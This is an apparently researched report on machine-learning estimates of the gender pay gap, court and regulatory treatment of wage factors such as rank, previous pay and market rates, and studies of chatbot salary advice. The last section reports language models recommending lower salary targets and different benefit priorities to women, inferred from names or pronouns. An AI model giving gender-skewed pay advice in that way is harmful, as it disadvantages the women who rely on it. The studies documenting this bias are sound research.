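In *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024) estimated the unexplained gap with a *foundation model*, a model that developers train on a very large dataset and then adapt to a narrower task. They trained their model, CAREER, on about 24 million résumés to predict people's next jobs, and it learned to summarize each career in 64 numbers. They then adapted it using about 91,000 observations from 1990 to 2019 in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the American family survey that Blau and Kahn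 used.

Researchers usually adapt such a model by *fine-tuning* it, which means continuing to train it on the new data, here to predict wages as well as possible. Vafa and colleagues show that this can bias the estimated gap, because a summary that predicts wages well may omit information that matters for comparing men and women.

Let the *pay error* be the average pay of men with a given summary, minus the average pay of men with the same full history. Let the *odds error* be the odds that someone with that summary is a woman, minus the odds for someone with that full history. If the gap is women's pay minus men's, the bias is

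(number of men / number of women) × average among men of (pay error × odds error)

Suppose a company has 100 male and 100 female managers and pays them according to their previous occupation, regardless of gender. The summary records only that they are managers. Male managers earn $48 on average, and the odds that a manager is a woman are 1.

| | Former engineers | Former secretaries |
|---|---|---|
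| Hourly pay | $50 | $40 |
| Men / women | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 |
| Pay error | 48 − 50 = −2 | 48 − 40 = 8 |
| Odds error | 1 − 20/80 = 0.75 | 1 − 80/20 = −3 |
| Pay error × odds error | −1.5 | −24 |

The average among men is 0.8 × (−1.5) + 0.2 × (−24) = −6. The summary therefore makes women appear to earn $6 less than comparable men, although men and women with the same history earn the same.

The bias disappears if the information the summary loses about pay is unrelated to what it loses about gender. Tuning the summary only to predict wages reduces the pay error but does not directly reduce the odds error. If former engineers earned only $1 more than former secretaries, dropping the distinction would hardly affect the wage predictions, but it would still create a false gap of 60 cents. Double selection solves the same problem for individual factors.

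Vafa and colleagues tried three corrections:

- *Multi-task fine-tuning* trains the summary to predict wages and gender at the same time.
- *Projection fine-tuning* alternates between the two goals, training for one until it stops improving and then for the other.
- *Difference-based fine-tuning* first builds separate models of pay and gender, then trains a new summary only to predict how women's pay differs from men's. This helps if the difference is simpler than the pay of either group.

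The corrections were tested on 270 datasets that combined real career histories with invented genders and wages, so the true gap was known. They generally gave more accurate estimates than tuning a model only to predict wages. The improvement was largest when the same features of a career affected both the invented gender and the invented wage, and small or absent when different features affected each.

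### What career histories explained

In the real survey data, full histories explained more of the gap than the usual factors did.

| Adjustment | Women's wages as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Standard wage factors, linear regression | 88.6% |
| Full history, projection | 90.4% |
| Full history, multi-task | 90.7% |
| Full history, difference-based | 93.4% |

The unexplained gap was 11.4% in the regression with the standard factors and between 6.6% and 9.6% with full histories, depending on which of the three corrections was used. The corrected estimates differ by up to 3 percentage points, more than the 1.8 points between the regression estimate and the nearest of them, so the size of the reduction is less certain than its direction.

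Vafa and colleagues prefer the difference-based estimate because it had the lowest error on a test of how well each model captures differences between women's and men's pay. But its error was less than 1% below the regression's, and the test measures the same quantity that difference-based fine-tuning is trained to minimize. In the invented datasets, the test was a moderately good guide to accuracy when the same features of a career affected both gender and pay, and a very poor one when they didn't.

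Other checks also support a smaller unexplained gap than regression gives. The main analysis excluded people whose histories implied a probability of being a woman below 1% or above 99%, about 16% of the sample. Stricter and looser limits barely changed the results. Doubly robust versions of the projection and multi-task estimates put women's wages at 90.0% and 90.2% of men's, compared with 86.8% for a doubly robust version of the regression.

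Job history explained more of the gap among older workers, who have had more time to follow different careers. It explained almost none of the gap among workers aged 25 to 34. The most useful histories for predicting pay included those of managers who had been computer scientists or engineering technicians. These managers earned more than other managers, and more than 80% of them were men. The histories of managers who had been secretaries or bookkeepers were also useful, and 79% of these managers were women.

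### A fuller control can be a stronger proxy

Career histories improved predictions of gender much more than predictions of pay. The score for predicting gender rose from 0.137 with the standard wage factors to 0.510 with full histories, on a scale where 0 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty. This means the probability that the model typically gave to a person's actual gender rose from about 55% to 71%. The share of wage variation that the model accounted for rose only from 42.8% to 51.5%.

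The smaller unexplained gap implies that men with careers more typical of women also tend to earn less, and that job history didn't explain the gap merely by revealing gender. If employers paid women less and ignored their previous jobs, men and women with the same history would still earn different amounts, and the unexplained gap would stay the same.

The reason they earn less is harder to establish. Vafa and colleagues suggest that managers with a technical background may have different skills, or may do different work under the same job title. Either would make job history relevant to productivity. But a woman may have become a secretary because employers wouldn't hire her as an engineer, in which case her history is a tainted variable. Employers may also undervalue experience in jobs that women usually do, whether the worker is a woman or a man. The model would predict wages equally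 well in all of these cases, so its accuracy can't show whether job history is a legitimate factor.

Because full histories predict gender so well, they could also make a salary model without a gender column reproduce more of the unexplained gap. The share it reproduces, R², is calculated differently from the 0.137 and 0.510, but if it rose by a similar amount, it would go from about one-seventh to one-half. Full histories can therefore help an auditor but also make a gender-blind salary model a worse guide to fair pay.

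Better prediction of gender also reduces the overlap between men's and women's career histories. If those histories identified everyone's gender with certainty, no woman could be matched with a comparable man, and the data could not show how much of the gap was unexplained.

### One average for very different gaps

A single adjusted gap can be correct on average and still describe few women accurately. Bach and colleagues allowed the gap to vary with characteristics such as marital status, occupation and education. Their data, from the 2016 American Community Survey, covered 642,229 Americans who worked full time all year. They used double selection to estimate each woman's gap, the expected difference between her pay and that of a man with the same recorded characteristics.

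| | High school education or less | Bachelor's degree or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, standard decomposition | 17% | 14% |
| Median of the individual gaps | At least 21% | About 9% |
| Women earning significantly less than comparable men | 90% | 40% |

About 4% of the graduates earned significantly more than comparable men. Another 56% had no statistically significant gap, but their pay was not necessarily equal, because a real gap can be measured too imprecisely to be significant. Even the median graduate's gap of 9% was not significant.

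In both groups, the gap was about 9 to 12 percentage points larger for women living with a husband than for women who had never married. It was about 5 points larger for women with children under 19 at home. The survey doesn't record career breaks, so part of the difference for mothers may come from experience they lost.

*The gender pay gap revisited* (Bonaccolto-Töpfer and Briel, 2022) used double selection on German survey data. Its estimate of the gap differed substantially from conventional ones, mainly because the method selected many interactions and squared terms. The gap can also vary between low and high earners. The working-paper version (Briel and Töpfer, 2020) started with more than 5,000 candidate terms and repeated the selection at several points of the wage distribution.

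The choice of method made little difference to the estimated gap at the mean and median, but a large difference at the bottom and top of the wage distribution. Conventional models showed a gap that grew as wages rose, which is often taken as evidence of a *glass ceiling* that keeps women out of the best-paid jobs. With automatic selection, the gap was larger at both ends than in the middle, and the evidence for a glass ceiling was weak.

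### Small datasets and known gaps

Flexible methods need a lot of data, and many employers have only a few hundred employees. In *Breaking down the Gender Pay Gap through a machine learning model*, Edelsztein and Waisbrot (2023) studied 4,922 men and 820 women working in information technology in Argentina who had answered an online salary survey. They trained a model made of many decision trees, then compared each person's predicted pay before and after changing their recorded gender.

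Women's median pay was about 19% below men's. Predicting everyone's pay first as a woman and then as a man gave medians 7.8% apart. The average difference between each person's two predictions was 6.9%, and counting every woman six times to balance the sample reduced that to 5.8%. Edelsztein and Waisbrot consider the last model fairer because it gives errors about women and men equal weight, but a smaller gap in its predictions doesn't show that women were paid more fairly.

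They also attribute the 7.8% to direct discrimination, which goes too far. The model accounted for only about half of the variation in pay, so it left out a great deal. It was also trained only to predict pay, and that kind of training biased the estimates from career histories. Such a model can use a factor related to gender, such as degree subject, in place of gender, and changing the gender column would then reveal only part of the gap. Because people chose whether to answer the survey, the results may not apply to other Argentine IT workers.

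To find out which method is more accurate, researchers need to know the true gap. In *Assessing Wage Inequality with Machine Learning*, Plüghan and Rehfeld (2026) invented payrolls and reduced women's salaries by known amounts. They compared linear regression with a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained the forest on the men's salaries and then used it to predict what the women would earn on the same terms.

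| True gap | 1,000 employees: regression | 1,000 employees: forest | 100 employees: regression | 100 employees: forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| 8.0% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| 13.5% | 13.2% | 13.4% | 14.7% | 16.0% |

With 1,000 employees, the regression and forest estimates of the unexplained gap differed by only 0.32 percentage points on average, even though the forest predicted individual salaries much better. With 100 employees, they differed by 1.27 points, and the forest was less accurate. Training the forest on the larger payroll and then applying it to the 100 employees made it more accurate than the regression in most cases. Plüghan and Rehfeld still prefer regression for formal reports because it is more stable and its coefficients are easier to explain.

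The test is weaker than the number of scenarios suggests, because the scenarios reuse the same invented employees. Each method is therefore wrong by nearly the same amount in every row. With 100 employees, for example, the regression overstates the gap by 1.2 to 1.4 points each time. The rows for each company size are close to a single test, and another random set of employees could have produced different errors. The invented payrolls also recorded every factor that systematically affected pay, which real payrolls don't.

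### Where the studies agree

Every study of real wages found an unexplained gap even with flexible methods. When researchers applied both a standard regression and a more flexible method to the same workers, the flexible method usually gave a smaller average unexplained gap.

| Study | Raw gap | Standard method | Flexible method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strittmatter and Wunsch, private sector | 18.6% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
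| Strittmatter and Wunsch, public sector | 13.9% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Vafa and colleagues | 22.5% | 11.4% | 6.6% to 9.6% |
| Edelsztein and Waisbrot | 19% | – | 5.8% to 7.8% |

The studies also suggest that the choice of algorithm matters less than how people's work is represented in the data. In Switzerland, adding interactions between variables and making closer comparisons changed the estimated gap, while selecting variables automatically hardly did. In Germany, automatic selection mattered mainly because it brought in interactions. In the United States, wage predictions improved because of detailed career histories, since a version of CAREER given only people's current jobs predicted wages about as well as an ordinary LASSO with detailed occupations.

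Strittmatter and Wunsch interpret their estimates as evidence about equal pay for equal work, taking people's choices as given. Someone who thinks employers limited those choices could accept the Swiss figure of 3.2% as accurate and still consider a much larger part of the 13.9% unfair.

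## Which wage factors do courts and regulators accept?

A court has to accept or reject a disputed wage factor in order to decide whether an employer owes a worker money, while economists can publish the pay gap with and without the factor and let readers decide which figure matters. The hardest cases concern a worker's job or rank, their previous pay, and the market rate for their work.

### A factor other than sex

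The main American law is the Equal Pay Act of 1963. A woman who sues under it must show that her employer pays a man in the same workplace more for equal work, meaning work that requires equal skill, effort and responsibility under similar conditions. She doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The employer must then prove that the difference comes from seniority, merit, the quantity or quality of what each person produces, or "any other factor other than sex".

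Federal appeals courts disagree about which factors the last defence covers. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, accepts only job-related factors. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in *Eisenhauer v. Culinary Institute of America* (2023) that the factor doesn't have to be job-related. If an employer paid an allowance to employees who were the main earners in their households, and most of the money went to men, it would probably have no defence under this Act in California but might have one in New York.

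Whether work is equal depends on what people do rather than on their job titles. Seyfarth's *2026 Developments In Equal Pay Litigation Book* (2026) describes a woman who did an assistant director's work while her official title was still supervising attorney. Her employer, a public agency, argued that state law gave it no power to raise her salary. The court replied that federal law forbids paying women less because of "mere job titles". A model that controlled for job title would have compared her with other supervising attorneys and could have missed the unequal pay.

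Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hiring and promotion as well as pay, and race as well as sex. Workers can sue for intentional discrimination or for *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group and the employer can't show that the business needs it.

### Tainted factors in court

When a Title VII case covers hundreds of employees, both sides often present regressions and disagree about whether to control for rank. *The Judicial Reception of Multiple Regression Studies in Race and Sex Discrimination Cases* (1980), Michael Finkelstein's early review of how judges treated such evidence, discusses the problem of tainted variables. A variable is tainted if the employer's own discrimination influenced it, and controlling for it hides part of the discrimination the court is trying to measure.

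In *James v. Stockham Valves & Fittings* (1977), a race discrimination case against an Alabama manufacturer, a federal appeals court considered the company's regression, which controlled for merit ratings and skill level. White supervisors gave the ratings, and skill level depended on the job class the company had assigned. The court pointed out that any racial bias in the ratings would carry over into the analysis.

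However, judges don't exclude rank merely because it could be tainted. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989), women on the faculty presented regressions that left out rank. The university offered evidence that it had awarded ranks fairly, and the court accepted rank as a proper control. The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) describes a similar disagreement among researchers. Including a tainted rank can understate the effect of gender, but a regression without rank can attribute pay differences to gender when they have another cause.

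The US Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) audited companies with federal contracts. In a 2018 directive, quoted in Trusaic's *Pay Equity Deep Dive Part III*, it said it would "test all variables for neutrality" and leave out any it found to be tainted by discrimination. At the invented firm that promoted half of its men and a quarter of its equally able women, this test would count against including rank, and a model without rank would show the whole $7,500 gap. The test needs good data on qualifications and on who applied for promotion, because a difference in ranks alone doesn't prove bias.

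### Missing factors

An employer can also challenge a regression for omitting factors that could affect pay. The leading case, *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), concerned race. North Carolina's Agricultural Extension Service had run a separate branch for Black staff until 1965 and had paid them less. In regressions that controlled for job title, education and length of service, Black employees earned $331 a year less than comparable white employees in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. An appeals court refused to rely on the regressions because they omitted other measurable factors that could affect pay.

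The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that leaving out a factor normally makes a regression weaker evidence, but that a court should still consider the regression. The plaintiffs only had to show that discrimination was more likely than not. The justices added that some regressions could be too incomplete to be relevant.

They also rejected the excuse that the disparity was old. The Service broke the law each time it paid a Black employee less than a similar white employee, even though the practice had begun before the law applied to the Service. An employer whose salary model carried an old disparity into this year's pay would find it hard to defend the disparity on the grounds of its age.

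After *Bazemore*, an employer usually can't rebut a regression just by listing the factors it omits. DCI Consulting's *OFCCP vs. Sub Contractor* describes a case in which an administrative law judge rejected a challenge to OFCCP's regression that only listed missing factors. This makes statistical sense because omitting a factor doesn't always bias the estimated gap, and when it does, the bias can favour the employer, as it did in the example of the technical certificates.

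Omitting a wage factor can also expose employers to lawsuits when they try to correct a pay gap. Virginia Commonwealth University raised women's salaries after a regression showed that they earned less than comparable men. The regression omitted measures of performance, and male professors sued. In *Smith v. Virginia Commonwealth University* (1996), a federal appeals court held that the omission raised enough doubt about the study to require a trial.

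### Oracle and the choice of jobs to compare

OFCCP's case against the software company Oracle depended on whether the pay model should control for job assignment. In its original complaint, according to the law firm Seyfarth, the agency controlled for job title, career level, specialty, experience and length of service, and still reported significant pay disparities. By the trial, it also accused Oracle of steering women into lower-paid jobs.

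The second accusation made the first harder to test, because job title and career level were themselves affected by discrimination if it was true, but leaving them out meant comparing people who did different work if it was false. OFCCP's expert, Janice Madden, analysed pay within broad job functions such as product development.

In September 2020 Judge Richard Clark recommended dismissing the case. JD Supra's *OFCCP Loses Oracle Case At Trial* (2020) quotes his criticisms. He found that the pay analysis was "highly aggregated", didn't compare people who did similar work, and used "very rough estimates" of education and experience. On the steering claim, he wrote that the model "does not attempt to study steering" and ignored the main influence on which job an employee held.

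The criticism of the steering claim is sound. Testing the claim requires a model with job level as the outcome, as in the dispute over Google's levels.

The decision carries limited weight as precedent because it was only a recommendation, and the government chose not to appeal. In the US Department of Labor's *Statement by OFCCP Director Craig Leen* (2020), Leen said the judge based much of his opinion on witness credibility and a lack of supporting qualitative evidence. HR Dive (2020) quotes him as adding that OFCCP "no longer evaluates compensation in the manner rejected" by the judge.

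Women at Oracle also brought a class action under California's equal pay law, using a narrower comparison. Their regression, described in Seyfarth's *18th Annual Workplace Class Action Report* (2022), showed that women earned about $13,000 a year less than men with the same job code. Oracle replied that people with the same code could do work requiring different skill, effort or responsibility. According to Insurance Journal's *Oracle Women Fought 7 Years for Equity* (2024), the judge eventually agreed that a trial for more than 3,000 employees in 125 job classifications would be unmanageable. The women settled for roughly one or two extra paychecks each.

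That ruling concerned whether the women could sue together, not whether Oracle had underpaid them. But an employer can use the argument about job codes to keep asking for finer comparisons. The class averaged about 24 women per classification, and dividing those groups further would leave many women without a comparable man.

### Federal enforcement since January 2025

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, which had given OFCCP its power to investigate contractors for discrimination by sex or race. The agency thus lost its authority to demand a contractor's payroll and check whether sex discrimination had affected employees' ranks. In April he ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles Title VII complaints, then told its staff to close, by the end of September, complaints based only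 on disparate impact.

Neither order changed the Equal Pay Act or Title VII, so workers can still sue, and *Bazemore* still applies to regressions in court. The orders mainly affect who looks for a pattern in pay. OFCCP could examine a payroll before anyone complained, but a woman who sues usually sees the payroll only after her case has begun. The retreat from disparate impact matters most for neutral-looking factors such as previous pay, which an employer can use without intending to harm women.

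### Previous pay

An employer who bases offers on previous pay carries over earlier employers' pay decisions. Suppose a woman earned $50,000 in her last job and an equally qualified man earned $60,000 in his. If their new employer gives each of them 5% more, they start on $52,500 and $63,000. The gap has grown from $10,000 to $10,500, but a model that controls for previous pay will show no unexplained gap.

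The Fresno County Office of Education in California applied a 5% rule like this to Aileen Rizo, a mathematics consultant who joined in 2009. The office put her on the lowest step of its pay scale, and she later learned that a male colleague had started on a higher one. In *Rizo v. Yovino*, the county argued that previous pay was a factor other than sex.

The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 2018, but the Supreme Court set the ruling aside because a judge in the majority had died before the Ninth Circuit issued it. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result, holding that previous pay isn't a job-related factor and can't justify a difference in pay, either alone or combined with other factors. An employer may still consider the skills or experience that a high salary might reflect, as long as it looks at them directly.

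Other courts are more lenient. The Seventh Circuit has accepted previous pay as a factor other than sex, while the Tenth and Eleventh Circuits don't accept it as the only reason for a difference in pay. The disagreement is partly about whether a new employer is responsible for a difference that comes from an old salary it didn't set but chose to copy.

More than 20 states have avoided the question by forbidding employers to ask about previous pay. In *Perpetuating Inequality* (2020), Bessen, Denk and Meng compared changes in places with and without bans. After a ban, pay for people who changed jobs rose by about 5% on average, by 8% for women and by 13% for African Americans. Employers also stated salaries in job advertisements more often, so some of the increase may have come from applicants knowing what to ask for. The figures cover only job changers, so the effect on the gap among all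 workers would be smaller.

Applicants can also volunteer their salary history when employers may not ask for it. In *Do Workers Comply with Salary History Bans?* (2020), a survey by Agan, Cowgill and Gee, 25% of American workers said they would disclose their salary whether or not an employer asked, and 58% said they would do so only if asked. Men were more willing to disclose than women. If well-paid applicants disclose their salaries, employers may assume that those who don't earned little. The bans generally let employers ask what salary an applicant wants, so the gap in requested salaries on Hired could also arise under a ban.

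### Market rates

American courts have distinguished between paying women less for the same work and paying less for work that women usually do. At Corning Glass Works, women inspected glass by day and men did it at night. State laws had barred women from working nights, and men had refused to do the job at women's wages, so the company paid the men more. In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the pay difference violated the Equal Pay Act, because Corning couldn't pay women less for the same work just because they would accept less.

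Employers have more freedom to follow market rates when women and men do different jobs. A study for the State of Washington had found that jobs held mostly by women paid about 20% less than jobs held mostly by men that evaluators rated as equally demanding. In *AFSCME v. Washington* (1985), the Ninth Circuit allowed the state to keep following market rates, because Title VII didn't require it to correct an inequality it hadn't created. Under this reasoning, women have no remedy if employers throughout a market pay an occupation less because women do it.

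British law lets a woman compare herself with a man in a different job if the two jobs are of equal value, judged by demands such as effort, skill and decision-making. The employer then has to identify a *material factor* that explains the difference in pay. If the factor puts women at a particular disadvantage, the employer must also show that relying on it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

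A shortage of candidates may justify only part of a pay difference. In *Enderby v. Frenchay Health Authority* (1993), a speech therapist compared her pay with that of pharmacists, whom the health service found harder to recruit. The European Court of Justice held that if a court can determine what share of a difference comes from market forces, it must accept that share as justified. The parties had agreed on 10%. At that share, £500 of a £5,000 difference would be justified. This resembles dividing a pay gap into explained and unexplained parts, except that the law already treats a shortage of candidates as a legitimate factor.

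More than 3,500 shop workers at the clothing retailer Next used British law to claim the same pay as its warehouse workers. A tribunal found the two jobs were of equal value. Warehouse workers' basic pay was 92 pence an hour higher, according to Scottish Legal News' *Employment Appeal Tribunal allows Next's appeal against equal pay claims*. Women made up 77.5% of the shop workers, and men made up 52.8% of the warehouse workers.

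The Employment Tribunals' *Reserved Judgment* (2024) treated different parts of pay separately. The tribunal accepted Next's productivity and attendance bonuses for warehouse workers, and that Next had to pay the market rate to staff its warehouses. But it found that Next kept basic pay lower in its shops only to keep costs down, which isn't a legitimate aim by itself. It also found that the company was profitable and could have afforded to pay both groups equally.

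Next also argued that shop workers preferred shop work. When it invited them to transfer to warehouses in 2021, almost nobody accepted. The tribunal gave this little weight, because the workers would have had to leave family and friends and move to another part of the country for slightly higher pay in a job of equal value. It did accept that the attractions of shop work, such as a clothing allowance, somewhat reduced the disadvantage of lower pay.

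In September 2026 Mr Justice Bourne, in the Employment Appeal Tribunal, reversed the decision on basic pay. His summary, reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *1) Next Retail Ltd 2) Next Distribution Ltd v Thandi and others* (2026), explains that the first tribunal had focused on why the shop workers earned less, when it should have asked why the warehouse workers earned more. Next paid them more to recruit and retain staff, and it didn't have to justify leaving shop pay where it was. Lewis Silkin's *Next successfully appeals equal pay ruling* (2026), by a law firm that advises employers, sets out which differences survived:

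| Part of pay | Tribunal, 2024 | Appeal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic hourly pay | Not justified | Justified by recruitment and retention |
| Night premium | Not justified | Not justified, because Next shortened the paid hours for shop workers only to save money |
| Overtime premium | Not justified | Not justified, because it had no link to recruitment |
| Paid rest breaks | Not justified | Not justified, because Next removed them from shop workers to save money |

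Lewis Silkin also lists Sunday premiums among the differences that Next justified. But Leigh Day, which represents the shop workers, reports in *Appeal Tribunal leaves core equal pay findings intact* (2026) that the question of whether Next justified them will go back to the first tribunal.

Leigh Day objects that Next pays market rates in both places, so the defence allows the market conditions that caused the unequal pay to justify it. Bourne answered that paying warehouse workers more "simply because warehouse workers tend to be paid more" could embed discrimination, but that Next actually needed staff.

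That distinction is clear in principle but may not separate many real cases, because the wage an employer needs to offer depends on what other employers pay. If they all undervalue shop work, Next can staff its shops at low wages without ever needing to raise pay to recruit. The first tribunal had found that Next never needed to pay above the market rate to staff its warehouses. Someone who thinks an employer should be responsible only for pay gaps it causes will still find the appeal ruling reasonable, because Next didn't set the market rate.

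Leigh Day plans a further appeal. A larger case against the supermarket chain Asda has reached the same question. *More than 60,000 Asda workers begin final stage* (Ingham, 2026) reports that tribunals have already found many of the shop jobs equal in value to depot jobs, and that Asda now has to give a reason unrelated to sex for the difference in pay. The workers' union puts the difference at more than £3 an hour.

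### Switzerland's official regression

British tribunals judge each factor after a dispute begins. The Swiss government instead publishes a regression with a fixed list of factors. Its free tool, Logib, predicts the logarithm of monthly pay, converted to a full-time equivalent, from a gender indicator and five wage factors:

- years of education
- years with the employer
- potential experience, and its square, which allows pay to grow more slowly later in a career
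- the skill level the job requires
- the person's position in the company hierarchy

Since July 2020, Swiss employers with at least 100 employees have had to analyse their pay for gender differences, using Logib or another sound method. The law sets no penalty for finding a gap, but the federal government can check the pay of companies that bid for its contracts.

Logib's standard model leaves out performance ratings, actual experience, part-time status and family circumstances, partly because the tool needs data that every employer can supply in the same form. Some of these factors could also bring discrimination into the model. A manager's ratings may be biased, and including actual experience would make career breaks a reason for lower pay. Logib uses potential experience instead, so an employer who considers actual experience legitimate will think Logib overstates the company's pay gap.

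The tolerance threshold for government contracts is 5%, which leaves some room for legitimate factors missing from the model. A company exceeds it only if its unexplained gap is statistically significantly above 5%, so the result depends on the company's size as well as its pay. Suppose a large and a small company both have an estimated gap of 7%. If the large company's standard error is 1 percentage point, its estimate is two standard errors above the threshold, and it would fail a conventional one-sided test. The small company would pass if its standard error is 2 points, because its estimate is then only one standard error above the threshold.

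Researchers have criticized the model for including position and skill level, because employers decide whom to promote and how to grade each job. The invented firm with biased promotions could pass with a gap of zero. Reporting the result with and without position would show how much position affects it, but a contract rule needs a single number.

Logib also adds up the effects of the factors and leaves out most interactions between them. Strittmatter and Wunsch found a smaller unexplained pay gap when they compared men and women who were more alike. A similar reduction could determine whether a company near Logib's threshold passes.

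### The EU Pay Transparency Directive

The European Union's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive requires employers to use objective, gender-neutral criteria to group workers who do the same work or work of equal value, but it doesn't prescribe a regression. The criteria must include skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, along with any other factors relevant to the job. Employers must not undervalue soft skills, which matter in many jobs that women usually do. They also can't ask applicants about previous pay.

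Employers with at least 100 workers will have to report their pay gaps, with the first reports due in June 2027 from those with at least 150. An employer has to carry out a *joint pay assessment* with workers' representatives if three conditions hold:

1. Women's and men's average pay differs by at least 5% in some category of workers.
2. The employer has not justified the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria.
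3. The employer has not corrected the difference within six months of reporting it.

The assessment covers the reasons for the differences and the measures needed to remove them. It also covers how many women and men got raises after returning from parental leave, if others in their category got raises while they were away.

The directive and Logib use the same percentage for different quantities.

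| | Swiss Logib | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Gap compared with 5% | Unexplained gap across the company | Difference in average pay within a category |
| Factors allowed for at this stage | The five in the model | Only those that define the category |
| Test of statistical significance | Yes | No |
| Possible consequence | Trouble with federal contracts | A joint pay assessment |

Under the directive, much depends on how the employer groups jobs into categories. One of the invented firms paid everyone in the warehouse $19.20 an hour and everyone in the office $16.80, so men averaged $18.72 and women $17.28. If the two jobs are of equal value, they belong in one category, and the firm has to justify the 7.7% gap. Putting them in separate categories would make the gap in each zero, leaving the firm nothing to justify. The directive therefore gives workers' representatives a role in setting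 the criteria for the categories.

An employer can still rely on performance or experience to justify a pay difference, but must show that these factors are objective and that it applied them without regard to gender. Market rates may be accepted too, since *Enderby* was a ruling on European law. Lewis Silkin advises employers in the EU to examine their reasons for relying on market rates, because the Next appeal allowed the defence only where there was a genuine business need.

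Most workers can't yet use these rules against a private employer, because a directive generally needs national legislation to take effect between private parties. The deadline for that legislation was June 2026, but only four countries had implemented the directive by 25 June, according to Euronews' *Which EU countries fight pay gaps?* (2026). By 18 September, five had done so: Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia. Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) reported that Belgium, Estonia and Poland had adopted some of the rules and that 13 countries were working on bills. Austria, Croatia, Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Luxembourg had published no legislation.

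The European Commission can take countries to court for such delays, but Euractiv found that it had not started formal proceedings over this directive. A week later the Commission sent warning letters about several overdue directives, but *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026) doesn't list the pay directive among them.

Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems that make decisions about promotion or the terms of employment are high-risk, and these can include tools that set individual pay. An amendment postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

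## Do chatbots suggest lower salaries to women?

Workers as well as employers now use AI to estimate what a job should pay. In early 2026, Americans sent ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about wages and earnings, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026). HR Dive reports that in a Harris Poll survey of 2,131 US adults, one in three had asked AI about their salary, a raise, a bonus or how to negotiate. If chatbots suggest lower salaries to women, they could recreate the gap between the salaries men and women requested on Hired before the platform began pre-filling the salary field.

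### How gender gets into the advice

A salary regression has a fixed list of wage factors, and an auditor can read the coefficient on each one. A *language model*, the type of program behind ChatGPT, generates an answer from patterns in its training text, and any word in the conversation can affect the salary it suggests. It has no gender column to delete, and a user can't look up how much her degree or career break counted.

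A chatbot may infer a user's gender from her name, a pronoun or something she mentioned weeks earlier. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) uses the term *implicit personalization* for models inferring a user's background from clues in the text and adjusting their answers to it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examines how stereotypes affect those inferences. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, point out that a chatbot with a memory may already have stored a user's gender when she asks about pay. Conventional salary models also pick up gender through proxies, but a long conversation contains many more of them.

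### Prompts that differ only in gender

To test for a gap, researchers write a prompt, change only the gender cue, and send each version to the model many times, starting a new conversation each time. Since everything else is the same, a reliable difference between the average answers must come from the cue. Hiring experiments with identical résumés work the same way.

The question has to be repeated because a model can answer it differently each time. In an article about Sorokovikova's study, The Next Web (2025) described ChatGPT's o3 model suggesting $280,000 to a female applicant and $400,000 to a male one. One pair of answers doesn't show how much of the $120,000 difference was due to chance, and o3 isn't among the models the study lists.

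An average gap can also come from a minority of the answers. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT tended to suggest salaries in steps of $5,000. An average gap of $1,000 can therefore mean that one answer in five was $5,000 higher for men, while the median was the same for both.

### Four models, 80,000 queries

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, reported the results of 86,000 queries in two studies. The first used 6,000 open-ended questions modelled on what mid-level and senior professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach. The prompts explicitly stated the user's gender. The user was 35 or 45 years old and worked as a marketing manager, a computer and information systems manager or a management consultant. The recommended salaries were on average $2,408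 higher for men than for women (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720), and they were higher for men in all six combinations of age and occupation.

The second study tested preregistered hypotheses by sending 20,000 queries to each of four models. It signalled gender only through first names and matching pronouns. All four models recommended a higher target salary for men. The difference ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in between.

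Across all the queries, men's targets were $5,820 higher than women's, but Born and colleagues warn against relying on that number because it depends on how much weight each model gets. With equal numbers of queries per model, it is close to a simple average of the four models' gaps. The three models other than Claude must therefore average about $2,460, so including Claude more than doubles the average gap. A reader who wants to know how a particular chatbot behaves needs that model's figure.

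The models also suggested a wider negotiating range for men. Claude's range was $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 for women, and GPT-5.4-mini's was $57,618 for men and $55,093 for women. Born and colleagues think the wider range encourages men to consider more possible outcomes. Part of the difference may come from men's higher targets, if a model sets the range as a percentage of the salary.

### Parental leave for women, equity for men

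The models also gave advice on terms other than salary. In the first study, they mentioned standard benefits such as health insurance about equally often for both genders, but the rates differed for less common benefits. In the second study, each model ranked the same 25 terms of employment by priority. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank a term higher for women.

| Term | Share of mentions that went to women, first study | Odds ratio, second study |
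|---|---|---|
| Childcare support | 80% | – |
| Parental leave | 69% | 2.26 |
| Remote or hybrid work | – | 2.32 |
| Flexible hours | – | 1.61 |
| Salary increase | – | 0.75 |
| Relocation assistance | – | 0.63 |
| Severance package | 36% | 0.73 |
| Stock options or equity | 39% | 0.61 |
| Client engagement | 11% | – |

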